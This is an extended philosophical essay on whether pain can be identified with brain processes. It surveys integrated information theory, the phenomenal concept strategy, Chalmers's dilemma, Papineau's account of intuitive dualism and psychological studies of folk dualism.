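Polger and Sufka don't think a list of matches is enough. Chemists can identify gold with the element whose atomic number is 79 because atomic theory explains what makes something an element. A person who accepts the theory can wonder whether 79 is the right number, but not whether gold has an atomic number. Someone with good evidence for atomic theory could also have known that uranium was some type of atom before anyone had worked out its atomic number. They think we are in that position with pain.

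Polger and Sufka admit that neuroscientists don't yet have anything like atomic theory. They rely partly on the theory of evolution, which helps explain what pain is for. People who are born unable to feel pain fail to notice their injuries and often die in childhood. As they acknowledge, though, this explanation doesn't imply that pain is a brain process, and dualists accept evolution too.

The comparison with uranium therefore seems premature. The chemist already had a theory of what elements were, but Polger and Sufka are predicting that we will have one for sensations. Their evidence is also about what happens when people are in pain, and identity conditions have to cover what *would* count as pain, including in creatures built differently. They mention Chalmers and Jackson's demand for a derivation but set it aside in a note because it does not convince them.

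Their case would be much stronger if a general theory of sensory systems predicted something new about how pains feel, such as that two injuries nobody had thought to compare would feel alike. If this proved true, we could give the theory some of the trust we give to chemistry. A dualist could still treat it as a theory of the laws he thinks connect brain states to feelings, but he would have had to take it from others.

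### Does the feel of pain suit its role?

Levine complained that nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit the feel of pain better than any other feel. Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, replies that he looked for the fit in the wrong place. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In human beings, C-fibre firing plays pain's functional role.
2. The feel of pain suits this role much better than the feel of pleasure or the smell of petrol would.
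3. So we can explain why C-fibre firing goes with the feel of pain and not with one of those.

She supports the second step by listing what pain is like. It is unpleasant, so we try to stop it. It seems to be in a certain part of the body, so we know where to look. Worse injuries usually hurt more. She writes that if God had used smells instead of pain, he would have needed a different one for each part of the body. Someone who fell and hurt a knee and a hand might smell onion and burnt toast together and have trouble telling them apart. Pleasure would be no better, because people don't normally try to get away from it. We can imagine a man who flees from pleasure because he thinks it is a sin, but we understand him only because he still finds it pleasant.

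This is a good answer to Levine's claim that the link is arbitrary, but pleasure and the smell of petrol are easy cases. An itch is harder, because it is also unpleasant, has a location and varies in strength, so most of Farkas's list applies to it. She could say that an itch feels like something to scratch and a burn feels like something to get away from. That seems right, but it may not capture the whole difference in how they feel.

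The clinical cases make this problem clearer. The stroke patient had an unpleasant feeling that he wanted to avoid, though he felt no ordinary pain. Patients with asymbolia say they are in pain but hardly try to avoid it. Both cases support Farkas's view that it is the unpleasantness that leads to avoidance. But whatever asymbolia patients still feel when someone pricks them no longer has that role, so its fit with avoidance can't explain why it feels as it does.

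The explanation may also run in the other direction, from how pain feels to what it does. Farkas favours a view she calls "phenomenal functionalism", on which an experience has its functional role because of how it feels. On this view, we avoid pain because it is unpleasant, yet a physiologist explains the same avoidance by tracing nerves and muscles. An identity theorist can say that these are one explanation, since the unpleasantness is part of the mechanism. Farkas thinks her view is neutral about physicalism, so she would need another way to reconcile the two explanations.

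She concedes that the fit may not explain why pains feel exactly as they do, since it would seem just as good if every pain felt slightly stronger. She thinks closer study of how experiences resemble one another might rule out such shifts, as some philosophers think it has ruled out swapping red and green. She also concedes that the fit doesn't explain why there are any feelings at all. One of the brain's two main pathways for vision guides our movements without giving rise to experience, and her argument doesn't explain why the other does give rise to it.

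### An identity that starts from experience

*Integrated information theory* is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and his colleagues have developed since the early 2000s. Its supporters accept that older identity theories left a gap, but think they can avoid it by starting from experience rather than from the brain.

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with five features that they think every experience must have: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has a structure. They then look for a physical version of each feature, where "physical" means having causes and effects that an observer could test. For example, because an experience is unified, the system behind it must affect itself as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not.

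For a system that meets all five conditions, they work out which states each group of its parts could have come from and could lead to, and how these causes and effects overlap. They call the resulting pattern a Φ-structure ("phi-structure"). They propose an "explanatory identity" in which the experience *is* this structure, its shape accounts for how the experience feels, and a number calculated from it, Φ, accounts for how much consciousness there is. So they identify the cook's pain with a pattern in what her nerve cells can do to one another, not with the firing of those cells.

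In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) defend this identity against the charge that it is brute. They agree that if we start from physics and match a brain process with a feeling, the match will always seem brute, however detailed. But they derived their physical description from features of experience, and they think the shared structure makes the identity intelligible. Their best example is visual space. The feeling that space is spread out has parts that contain and overlap one another, so they look for causal structures whose parts do the same.

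This is more than most identity theorists have offered, because it gives a puzzled reader a structure to recognise in both the experience and the physical system. But how a theorist arrived at an identity doesn't determine whether it is brute. We can agree that experiences and some physical systems are unified, and still ask why physical unity should feel like anything. And because the physical description was designed to match experience, the match is weaker evidence than it would be if people had reached the two descriptions independently.

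Their approach also works least well for the cook's question. Hendren and colleagues admit that people can't break a colour or a pain into parts by introspection, as they can with a view of a room. They call the theory's account of colour a "placeholder" for a causal structure that nobody has yet found, and they don't offer one for pain.

One proposed test uses people's judgements of how similar more than ninety colours look. In principle, researchers could calculate the causal structures of the brain cells that respond to each colour, and check whether the structures for red and orange are more alike than those for red and blue. A match would be progress, because nobody used those judgements to design the theory. A similar match for burns, cramps and itches would explain why some of these sensations feel more alike than others. But the test is a long way off, since researchers know too little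 about the cells involved and the calculations are very demanding.

### Explaining feeling as a function

Chalmers wrote that no explanation of a cognitive function would automatically explain experience. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, suggest that he could say this only because he was thinking of functions such as vision. *Affect*, the good or bad feeling that goes with hunger, thirst or pain, may be different. They think that explaining what feeling does "will automatically explain experience".

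Their account starts from the fact that an animal has several needs and cannot attend to all of them at once. Reflexes meet most of these needs without any feeling. When reflexes don't work, as when an animal can't get enough air in a burning building, it has to try something new and find out quickly whether it is helping. Feeling, they propose, is how it finds out. They think that any state with this job must have three features:

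1. It is good or bad *for the animal*. A lack of oxygen is not bad for the universe.
2. It differs in kind from the states that track other needs. An animal that scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation can't add these up to 16 out of 20 and then work on the heat alone, because it would suffocate.
3. It takes priority over the animal's other needs for the moment. A person listening to a long lecture may notice a full bladder only when the lecture ends.

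Solms and colleagues conclude that such a state is subjective, has a quality and stands out from other states, and that a feeling is a state with these properties.

The argument seems weakest where they say they are using these words in a deflationary sense. Their example of a difference in quality is the difference between weight and height, which also cannot be added together. But neither weight nor height feels like anything, and something can be bad for a tree without the tree minding it. A state could therefore have all three features in the deflationary sense without being felt. If they mean the words in the fuller sense, a state with all three features would be a feeling, but the mechanism hasn't been shown to produce such a state.

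Solms and colleagues also argue that if we swapped one person's pleasure for another's pain, the two would soon make fatal choices, whereas swapping red and green would change nothing. This argument resembles Farkas's and has the same limit. As they concede in a note, it shows only how an affect must feel *if* it is conscious.

They are building a simple artificial agent on these principles, with three needs to meet in a simulated world. They predict that it will keep returning to a place where misleading signals had made it expect its needs would be met, much as zebrafish return to a place where they received a drug. They don't regard this behaviour as proof of feeling, because an agent without any experience could pass the same test if it had a faulty sensor. They think we have to judge by the mechanism instead. That judgement depends on whether their account of feeling is correct, so the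 agent can't be evidence for that account.

Human beings could supply some of the evidence, because they can say what they feel. Suppose experimenters kept a painful stimulus constant and changed only how urgently a person's brain had to deal with it, compared with her other needs. If her pain itself came and went with that priority, and not just her willingness to mention it, we would have good reason to think that setting priorities helps determine whether she feels an injury. That would be an advance on knowing that certain brain areas are active when people are in pain, and it would give us something specific to look for in an octopus, although Block's doubt about creatures so unlike us would remain.

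## Is the gap in our concepts and not in the world?

However much physiologists learn about C-fibre firing, it seems that nobody will be able to reason from their findings alone to the thought "this hurts". Many physicalists accept this. They think the cook's pain is a single state of her brain, but she has two ways of thinking about it that are too different for her to reason from one to the other.

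A *phenomenal concept* is a way of thinking of an experience by what it is like, which people usually gain by having the experience. Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, gives the example of someone who stubs her toe and thinks "I hate this experience." She is using the pain itself to think about what she hates, though she could also think of it as the result of some neural state, or as what people feel when they stub their toes.

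Daniel Stoljar named this response the *phenomenal concept strategy*. Its defenders try to show that a brain could contain such concepts, and that anyone who had them would find an explanatory gap even if everything were physical. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, thinks the strategy fails, but he calls it perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist. If it worked, we would have a physical explanation of why we find a gap, even if we still had none for consciousness itself.

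### How phenomenal concepts might work

Brian Loar gave the classic account in 1990, and Chalmers summarises it. A walker in the desert may recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither could tell from their concepts alone that they were thinking of the same thing. Loar called the walker's concept *recognitional* and thought that phenomenal concepts were recognitional too. Suppose the cook has studied physiology. When she burns herself a second time, she can think "that again", and she can also think "my C-fibres are firing". On Loar's view, both thoughts may be about the same state, even though she can think the first without thinking about fibres.

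The walker recognises the cactus by how it looks to him, which is a different property from being that kind of cactus. If the cook knew her C-fibre firing by some further property, such as its painful feel, Max Black's objection would return. Loar therefore held that she recognises her pain by the pain itself, with no second property in between. Chalmers complains that Loar never explains how anyone could recognise a state of nerve cells in this way. Loar defended his view by saying that dualists believe the same thing about pain, so physicalists may believe it too. That seems too easy, since a physicalist, unlike a dualist, can't treat this kind of access as a basic feature of the mind.

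In his 2002 book, Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. We can refer to a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, he thought, the cook can think of her pain as "the experience: ___", where her pain, or a pain she imagines, fills the blank. If she thinks of the same state as "nociceptive-specific neuronal activity", her thought contains no pain.

Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, gives up this account for two reasons. First, the cook can truly think the next day, "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it". If the thought had to contain the pain or an imagined copy, it could never be true. Second, the formula uses the general notion of "experience", which the cook can't have formed by comparing her particular experiences, because she needs the formula to think about them. She might have taken the notion from everyday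 psychology, which treats experiences as inner causes of behaviour. But then it would be contradictory to say that an experience has no effects, and Papineau doesn't think it is.

His new account begins with how we think about things we see. Someone who notices a bird in her garden stores a sensory *template*, a pattern that becomes active again when she later sees or imagines the bird. What she is thinking about depends on the kind of information she carries from one occasion to the next. If she expects to see the same missing claw, she is thinking of that particular bird. If she expects only that it will eat seeds, she may be thinking of the species. If she expects what she is encountering to stop when she shuts her eyes and go fuzzy when she is tired, she is thinking of her visual experience.

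Papineau expects pain to work in much the same way. The cook might learn that what she is feeling eases under cold water and throbs at night. When she thinks of it by reactivating the template, her thought involves a pain or a faint copy of one. She can also move what she has learned into a mental file that does not use the template, which lets her think truly that she isn't in pain now. The concept refers to pain because its function is to gather information about pain. He accepts that a mental symbol that felt like nothing could refer to pain in the same way if it had the same function.

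In *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, Carruthers thinks our ordinary concept of pain may combine pain's functional role with an ability to recognise pain directly. From the second part alone we can form the concept "this feel", which has no conceptual connection to any role. Suppose a physiologist gives the cook a complete account of her nervous system. She can still think "all that might be true of someone who lacked *this*" without contradicting anything in the account. Carruthers therefore agrees with Chalmers that nobody will ever derive "this feel is present" from the physical facts, but he thinks this is only because of the kind of concept "this feel" is.

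### What the strategy adds to the tautology objection

According to the bare tautology objection, the cook's question is confused. Macdonald (2004), in *Mary Meets Molyneux*, explains that many physicalists thought they needed to say more, because the identity for pain seems gappy, in Levine's sense, even to them. Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts can grant that the cook's question makes sense, because her two concepts leave open whether they pick out one state. They can also explain that no answer satisfies her because no reasoning will connect anything she learns about the state in physical terms to "this feel".

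Physicalists can also answer an objection to the comparison with water. If the lakes had contained XYZ instead of H2O, "water" would have referred to XYZ. Some philosophers think that a necessary truth has to be discovered only when it contains a word like this, because we have to investigate the world to find out what the word refers to. But "pain" would have referred to pain however things had turned out. So if pain were C-fibre firing, it seems we should be able to know this without any investigation. Papineau replies that the concept of pain could not have referred to anything else because it uses a sample of what it refers to. Having a sample doesn't tell us what the sample is, just as a child can keep a pebble in her pocket without knowing what it is made of.

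Carruthers thinks that an identity supported only by correlations would explain very little, perhaps just when our experiences start and stop. He would rather change the question, as astronomers did when they stopped asking why the sun moves across the sky and explained why it appears to. He says we should ask how a physical system could have states that seem private and impossible to describe, and that keep giving it the impression of a gap. A theory that answered this would also explain why the cook can always think that *this* might be missing. He thinks there would then be no fact left to explain, only another description of a fact already explained. Similarly, once we have explained why someone is holding up five fingers, we don't need a separate explanation of why the number of fingers is the smallest prime above three.

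But people who accepted the new astronomy stopped believing that the sun moved, whereas nobody expects the cook to stop believing that her burn hurts. Carruthers admits that this difference is significant. He answers that an explanation is complete when it leaves no question that we want answered, but the cook still wants to know why her brain state feels like something. The fingers are also an easier case, because anyone who knows what a prime number is can see why both descriptions fit the same hand.

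Some philosophers doubt that the phenomenal concepts the strategy requires exist. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, denies that any concept can be possessed only by people who have had a certain experience. On his view, Mary, who has never seen colour, can have the same concepts of colour experiences as everyone else. Macdonald discusses a man, blind from birth, who knows squares by touch and then gains his sight. If he applies the concept he already had to the squares he sees, a new kind of experience needn't bring a new concept. In experiments, very young infants can match shapes they feel with shapes they see, which supports her view. These objections count most against physicalists who say that Mary gains a concept she could not have had before. Someone could give up that claim and still hold that we think of pain in two ways that reasoning can't connect.

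### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues against every version of the strategy, whatever special features it gives to phenomenal concepts. He uses "our situation" to mean what we believe about our experiences and whether those beliefs are true and justified. The cook, for example, knows what her burn feels like and could not have worked this out from the physical facts.

1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the special concepts, or we cannot.
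2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why we have these concepts.
3. If we cannot, the concepts do not explain our situation.
4. So either the physical facts do not explain the concepts, or the concepts do not explain our situation.

The second line uses the same reasoning that led to the gap. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate of the cook who lacks her concept of pain, we still have to explain why the cook has it, so the gap has only moved from the pain to the concept.

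The third line concerns her zombie twin, who is physically just like her but feels nothing. If we can't conceive of a duplicate without the special concepts, the twin has them too. The cook is right when she says "I'm in pain, and physiology doesn't tell me why it feels like this". But the twin feels nothing, so she seems to be wrong when she says it, or at least to have less reason to believe it. If they share the concepts but not the situation, the concepts can't explain the situation. Chalmers needs zombies only to be conceivable here, not possible, and most physicalists who use the strategy grant that they are conceivable.

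Chalmers applies this to the quotation-mark account by imagining an engineer who builds a system with some neural state in the blank. She would expect the system to know that it was in *this* state, but not to know what the state was like. If she swapped in a different state that did the same job, the system would notice no difference. If she instead assumed from the start that the blank contained a feeling, the system might well know what the feeling was like, but she would have presupposed what she was trying to explain. Chalmers thinks that Papineau's account, which he reads in the first way, is too weak to explain what we know, and that physical facts can't explain Loar's account because it assumes too much.

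### Replies to the dilemma

Papineau thinks he can accept either option. On his view, the cook's concept of pain uses a pain, so we can think about the concept itself either in terms of what using it is like or in physical terms. If we think about it in the first way, we can conceive of a duplicate who lacks it. This is the same gap again, and he explains it the same way, because we are now using a phenomenal concept to think about a phenomenal concept. Chalmers objects that such explanations are either circular or endless. Papineau says he is "happy to go on as long as he is".

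The strategy was supposed to show that a gap like this could arise in a purely physical world, but a critic who doubts that pain could arise in such a world will doubt the same about the concept of pain. Chalmers concludes that the strategy gives no support to physicalism, not that physicalism is false. A physicalist therefore needs some other reason to think that the gap is compatible with physicalism.

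If we think about the concept in physical terms, the zombie twin has it too. Papineau argues that the twin's situation then matches ours. A zombie Mary would have to leave her room to gain a new concept, and zombie philosophers would argue about a gap. We imagine that zombies lack something, but if physicalism is true, we are imagining the impossible and learn nothing about ourselves from it. A silicon being with our functional organisation is a harder case, because a physicalist can allow that it might really feel nothing. Papineau says that even then it would be related to its own inner states just as we are to ours, and that we would lack whatever it had in place of consciousness. Chalmers answers that he is conceiving of a being with no such inner life to know about, not one with something else that is just as good.

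Katalin Balog argued in 1999 that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is telling the truth, because its word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says they are conscious only in the sense of having certain functions, and the other insists that there is more to their consciousness than that. If the speakers were human, Chalmers and most of his physicalist opponents would side with the second, but since they are zombies, the first seems to be right.

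Balog also described "Yogis", people who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states feel like nothing. If Yogis could exist, a zombie might know its own states in the same way. Chalmers allows that they might, but thinks that a Yogi who enters a new state learns only that this kind of state is this kind of state. She has no further question once she finds out which brain state triggers her recognition.

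This reply is strong because a Yogi's concept is as direct as Loar wanted, and needs no more connection to physiology than "this feel" does, yet it doesn't seem to leave anyone puzzled. A physicalist could say that we don't know what Yogis would find puzzling, but then it would be hard to use Yogis as evidence for the strategy.

Carruthers and Veillet also defend the strategy against Chalmers in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument* (2015) judges their defence and Balog's successful, but agrees with Balog that the two sides have reached a stalemate. That seems fair for the zombie argument. Whether the twin knows less than the cook depends on whether the cook's pain is anything more than what the twin has, and the two sides disagreed about that from the start.

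Foerster (2019) argues in *Epistemic Gaps and the Mind-Body Problem* that dualists need some reason to believe there is a gap at all, and that the reasons that might succeed would also vindicate the strategy. For instance, dualists often say that we can't analyse phenomenal concepts in physical terms. If that is why we can't derive the facts about pain from physical facts, our concepts already explain the gap. A dualist could reply that it also matters why we can't analyse the concepts this way, and that the reason may be that pain isn't physical.

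### A mind that could see the identity

Yetter-Chappell thinks physicalists concede too much when they say that *nobody* could know the identity by reasoning alone. She imagines a computer with two files. One contains a state of the computer itself, say circuits active in the pattern of a triangle. The other describes a grid of zeros and ones with the same pattern. A program could match the two files by their structure, and the match would fail if only one of them changed. In a list that pairs shapes with English words, by contrast, the pairing is arbitrary.

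Suppose a conscious being worked like this and knew all of physiology. The first time it felt pain, it would judge at once that the pain was C-fibre firing. Yetter-Chappell argues that if physicalism is true, the being would know this a priori, because the matching process would contain the state that made the judgement true. We find a gap only because our brains lack this wiring, and she suggests this lack may be a "rational defect".

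A dualist would say that the program matches a brain state with a description of that brain state, and that the pain is something else that accompanies it. Yetter-Chappell's argument assumes that the dualist is wrong. Even for a physicalist, the argument may offer less than the cook wanted. The matching would be unconscious, and Yetter-Chappell compares its result to our immediate sense that a simple argument is valid. Someone with this wiring would be sure that her pain was C-fibre firing, but she might still not understand how it could be that.

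### Gaps outside consciousness

In *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, Mehta thinks it is a mistake to look for something peculiar to phenomenal concepts, because similar gaps exist elsewhere. If someone claims that being good just is being what we desire to desire, we can learn all the psychology we like and still ask whether what we desire to desire is really good. It is also hard to see how believing that snow is white could be nothing more than having inner states with certain causes and effects.

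He offers one explanation for all of these. We think of bachelors through other concepts, such as "unmarried" and "man". A concept is *basic* if it refers to something without the help of other concepts. Anyone with a finite number of concepts must have some basic ones, because otherwise each concept would depend on others without end. If "pain" is basic, no definition tells us what a physical state would have to be like to be pain, so we would find a gap whatever pain was. On this view, being recognitional or quotational matters only because it makes a concept basic.

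An argument from the gap to dualism must also assume that basic concepts refer only to basic things, which Mehta thinks is false. He imagines a creature with built-in detectors for hydrogen, oxygen and chemical bonds, which applies its concept of water whenever the detectors identify something as H2O. The concept is basic because the creature can apply it without thinking about hydrogen or oxygen, even though water is made of smaller things. He suggests that evolution explains which of our concepts are basic. We have specialised systems for sensing our bodies and surroundings, for forming preferences and for working out what others think, and each needs concepts to pass information to the rest of the mind.

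The case of goodness may not help him much, because some philosophers have taken that gap, too, as a sign of something beyond the natural world. The creature is a better example, since nobody would conclude that its water was something extra. But if a chemist showed the creature how its detectors worked, it might well be satisfied, because it would see why it had been calling H2O "water". The cook would probably still want to know why C-fibre firing hurt, even after a physiologist showed her how her brain recognised it. A basic concept can explain why she cannot derive the facts about her pain, but it may not explain why she remains puzzled.

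### What would decide the matter

Mehta says we should test the identity with ordinary evidence, such as whether brain states resemble one another in the same way as the experiences they go with. A mismatch would count against the identity. But a dualist could explain a match by a law linking brain states to experiences, and the choice between the two views would again depend on considerations such as simplicity.

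The strategy depends on what a person learns when she first feels pain. Some physicalists say that she learns only something like "I am in this state now", which a zombie could learn too. Chalmers objects, with good reason, that what she learns is different from the knowledge we express with "I" or "now", which depends on our own standpoint. The man spilling sugar in the supermarket did not know that he was that man, but nobody else who knew all the objective facts could be ignorant of it in that way. By contrast, anyone could know all of physiology and still not know what the cook's burn is like for her.

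This argument doesn't refute Papineau. He thinks that what a person learns goes beyond this kind of knowledge, and that other people are ignorant of it because they lack the template. To win the argument, he would need to describe a system in purely physical terms and show that it would know its own states as we know our pains, and would keep asking about them where a Yogi would stop. Chalmers would need a reason to think that no physical description could show this, and that reason could not be that a zombie would obviously know less.

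## Why the question still seems open to people who accept the identity

Many physicalists who accept that pain is C-fibre firing still ask why C-fibre firing hurts. Papineau thinks they ask because they don't fully accept the identity. At some level, he says, we all take the pain and the firing to be two things. We then want to know why this brain process produces a feeling when others don't, and why it produces that particular feeling. On his view, people who stopped believing that the two are distinct would have no further question to ask.

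Part of his evidence is how people talk. Many who say they reject dualism still say that the brain "generates" experience or gives rise to it. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a different thing, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. *Closet dualism and neuroscience* (Maoz and Mudrik, 2019) points out a related habit in prominent neuroscience texts of treating the brain and the person as two subjects, as in "my brain knew before I did". But people use such phrases loosely. A physics teacher may say that molecules hitting a container's walls give rise to the gas's pressure, without thinking that the pressure is anything extra. And as Chalmers told Clark, we can drop the phrase and still ask why certain physical systems are conscious.

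Papineau also cites how physicalists react to zombies. Someone who knows that Cicero was Tully finds it absurd that Cicero might have existed without Tully, because he would have had to exist without himself. A physicalist should find it just as absurd that a person's C-fibres might fire without any pain. Yet this strikes most physicalists as perfectly coherent at first, and they deny that it is possible only when they remember their theory. Papineau infers that they don't really believe the pain and the firing are the same.

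One could object that we associate names with descriptions. If we associate "Cicero" with the greatest Roman orator and "Tully" with the greatest Roman statesman, we can in a sense imagine Cicero without Tully, because the orator and the statesman might have been different people. Papineau answers that this makes the physicalist's reaction even stranger. When we use "pain" for how pain feels, we associate no such description with the word, so firing without pain should be harder to imagine than Cicero without Tully, but it is easier.

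This is a good argument against the view that the puzzle arises because we have two unconnected concepts, since "Cicero" and "Tully" are unconnected too. But it may not show that physicalists disbelieve their theory, because people can believe what they don't understand. To use Block's comparison, someone who accepted on trust that mass and energy are the same might see nothing absurd in the idea of one existing without the other.

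Papineau thinks physicalists will have to live with the feeling that pain is something more than a brain state. In the same way, he knows that the earth moves but still feels that he is standing on unmoving ground.

### Is the intuition evidence for dualism?

If nearly everyone feels that pain is more than a brain state, a dualist may think this counts in her favour. Papineau argues that it doesn't:

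1. The fact that people believe a theory supports it only if they would be more likely to believe it if it were true.
2. Every physical effect has a physical cause that is enough to produce it. So if dualism is true, epiphenomenalism is true as well, and experiences have no physical effects.
3. Beliefs are part of the physical world, since they make people say things.
4. So even if dualism is true, non-physical experiences don't cause anyone to believe it.
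5. So people would be just as likely to believe in dualism if it were false.

A dualist who thinks that pain moves the cook's hand rejects the second line, and can say that the pain also makes the cook think of it as non-physical. Papineau replies that few dualists today are willing to deny that physical effects have physical causes. That may be true of philosophers, but it seems less true of the people whose intuition he is discussing. Forstmann and Burgmer's *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)* reports four studies with 1,074 participants, in which one of the most popular views was interactionism, the view that mind and body act on each other. If interactionism is true, the intuition could be evidence for it, but the interactionist would still have to find a place in the brain where physical causes are not enough.

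Epiphenomenalists reply instead that the cook can know she is in pain even though the pain doesn't cause her to say so. If that knowledge doesn't depend on causes, perhaps the knowledge that pain isn't physical doesn't either. This seems to expect too much of introspection. The cook may be unable to doubt that she is in pain, but that doesn't show she can tell that the pain isn't physical.

So Papineau's argument works against epiphenomenalists, who need other support more than any other dualists because they hold that nothing a pain does can show that it exists. The argument also concerns only the fact that people have the intuition, and Chalmers's argument that physical descriptions yield only structure and function doesn't depend on how many people have it.

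### Where the intuition might come from

The simplest explanation is upbringing. Culture probably does shape the dualist intuition, but Western culture can't be its only source. Christian theology separates the soul from the body, and Richard Rorty thought that people who grew up with materialism would find nothing puzzling about the mind and the brain. But *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) reports that psychologists have also found dualist beliefs in young children and in small-scale societies, including some whose members don't openly discuss what other people are thinking.

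The psychologist Paul Bloom traces the sense that mind and body are separate to two systems present in infancy. One deals with objects, which are solid and move when something touches them, and the other deals with people, who move because of what they want and believe. A hand reaching for a cup engages both systems, because it is solid but moves without being pushed. People may resolve the conflict by concluding that the mind isn't physical. If so, people who are less inclined to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires should be less dualist. Consistent with this, Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that the psychologists Iris Berent and Rachel Theodore found autistic people more likely than others to see mind and body as one. Autistic people grow up in the same cultures as everyone else, so culture alone is unlikely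 to explain the difference.

Bloom's theory would explain why we so easily follow stories in which people swap bodies. Papineau objects that the theory implies beliefs should seem non-physical too, even when they don't feel like anything. A man may believe that Jack stole the tarts without thinking about it, and Papineau thinks nobody feels that this belief must be non-physical. Berent's research suggests that he is wrong. Her participants treat knowledge and beliefs as *less* bodily than seeing. They think beliefs are less likely to show up in a brain scan and more likely to survive death. These findings answer Papineau's objection but raise another. If people are more dualist about what they know than about what they see or feel, Bloom's theory doesn't explain why philosophers find pain so much more puzzling than belief.

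Papineau's own proposal, the *antipathetic fallacy*, is specifically about feelings. When the cook thinks about how her burn felt, the thought brings back a little of the pain. The thought "C-fibre firing" doesn't, so she may conclude that it leaves the pain out and must be about something else. This doesn't follow, because a thought about pain needn't contain any pain, just as a thought about fire needn't be hot.

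Pär Sundström objected that people should then make the same mistake about the statement "the experience of seeing something as red is John's most salient current experience". The first half may bring red to mind when the second half doesn't, yet we don't feel that John's experience must be something other than seeing red. Papineau suggests that we may secretly imagine red when we think of John's experience, or may not imagine it for either half. Either is possible, but unless psychologists can find out when people are imagining red, the proposal will fit whatever people say. Sundström's example also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that "John's most salient current experience" already describes something felt, unlike "C-fibre firing".

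People might also assume that introspection shows them the whole nature of an experience. When the cook attends to the pain of her burn, nothing about it seems physical, so she concludes that it isn't. Some philosophers defend this reasoning as an argument against physicalism. Papineau asks only whether it explains why people find dualism attractive, and he is unsure. The reasoning may be too sophisticated for people who have never thought about the mind and the brain, but such people may not have a dualist intuition to explain.

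Andrew Melnyk suggests that the question still seems open because of how we store information. When someone learns that Cicero was Tully, she can merge her two mental files on him. Melnyk proposes that our files on pain and on C-fibres are in different parts of the brain, perhaps sensory areas and language areas, so we can't merge them even when we accept the identity. Papineau points out that our concept of redness presumably involves sensory areas too, yet people don't obviously resist the idea that redness is a way of reflecting light. Melnyk answers that they do resist it, but attribute their unease to the experience of red rather than to the surface of a tomato. If Melnyk is right, a physicalist could sincerely believe the identity and still feel that something was wrong with it, so her unease would be a poor reason to call her a dualist.

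Several of these causes may work together, as Papineau says. They may also produce different intuitions. Closer to Truth's *mind body dualism as social signaling* separates the idea that experience can't be reduced to anything more basic from similar ideas about the self and the will. Stories about swapped bodies concern the self, and whatever makes them easy to follow may have little to do with why pain seems hard to explain.

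### What people say when psychologists ask

If Papineau is right that we are all intuitive dualists, most people should resist the claim that pain is brain activity. Díaz tested this prediction with 58 people online in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*. He told them that every pain goes with activity in one part of the brain, and that where in that part the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. Afterward, 79% agreed that the feeling of pain is just this activity, and 81% agreed that the activity fully explains pain's properties. They gave similar ratings to equivalent claims about water and H2O. In a second study, with 64 people, the results were much the same, even for those who read nothing about the research first.

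Díaz then told another 60 people that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that it is controversial whether they are the same thing. Agreement fell to 57% for the identity and 47% for the explanation. In his last study, 119 people also rated the science they had read about. Those who thought it good or complete were less likely to see a gap between pain and the brain. Their scores for reflectiveness and attention to their own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz concludes that people who see a gap are reacting to weak science and not to anything about consciousness, and he takes this to suggest that there is no hard problem.

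That conclusion goes too far. Someone may give the research a low mark because they already think that brain research can't explain pain. Díaz checked whether attention to one's feelings explained the low marks, and found that it didn't. But he measured this attention with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which has little to do with noticing how a burn feels. Still, his results are a problem for anyone who says that the intuition is universal.

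People seem less willing to identify the whole mind with the brain. Forstmann and Burgmer asked 206 students at a British university to rate statements from 1 to 7. The statements for reductive physicalism, including "the mind is identical to the brain", averaged 2.99, while those for interactionism averaged 4.94. However, the interactionism statements are only about mind and body affecting each other. A physicalist might agree with them, since worrying can cause a headache, so the survey may overstate how dualist people are.

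In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (Gottlieb and Lombrozo, 2017), 317 people rated whether science could one day fully explain each of 46 things, such as falling in love or reaching for objects. They were most doubtful about things that involve a feeling only the person having it can know. In a further study, 218 people rated separately whether outsiders could ever truly know that a person was experiencing something and whether it felt like anything. People doubted that science could explain something if they thought outsiders could never know, and whether it felt like anything made no further difference. The two ratings were closely related, so their effects are hard to separate, but the result suggests that ordinary doubts are more about whether scientists can check what someone feels than about why brain states feel like anything. On average, people leaned towards thinking that science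 could explain the things on the list.

Questionnaires can't detect a belief that people don't know they have, so Berent and Sansiveri measured how quickly people sort words. In one experiment, 32 students saw a word with two labels, such as "body" and "object", and pressed one key if the word fitted either label and another if it fitted neither. They were faster and more accurate when "body" was paired with "object" (for words like "chair") than when it was paired with "stuff" (for words like "sand"). When "mind" was one of the labels, the other made no difference. Later experiments used "solid" and "airy", and students did better when "mind" was paired with "airy". This was true even of people who said they rejected dualism.

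These results fit Papineau's claim that physicalists are dualists underneath, but they can also be read another way. A physicalist may think of the mind as something the brain does, and we don't think of activities as solid. A dance, for example, isn't solid, yet nobody thinks it is something over and above the dancers' movements.

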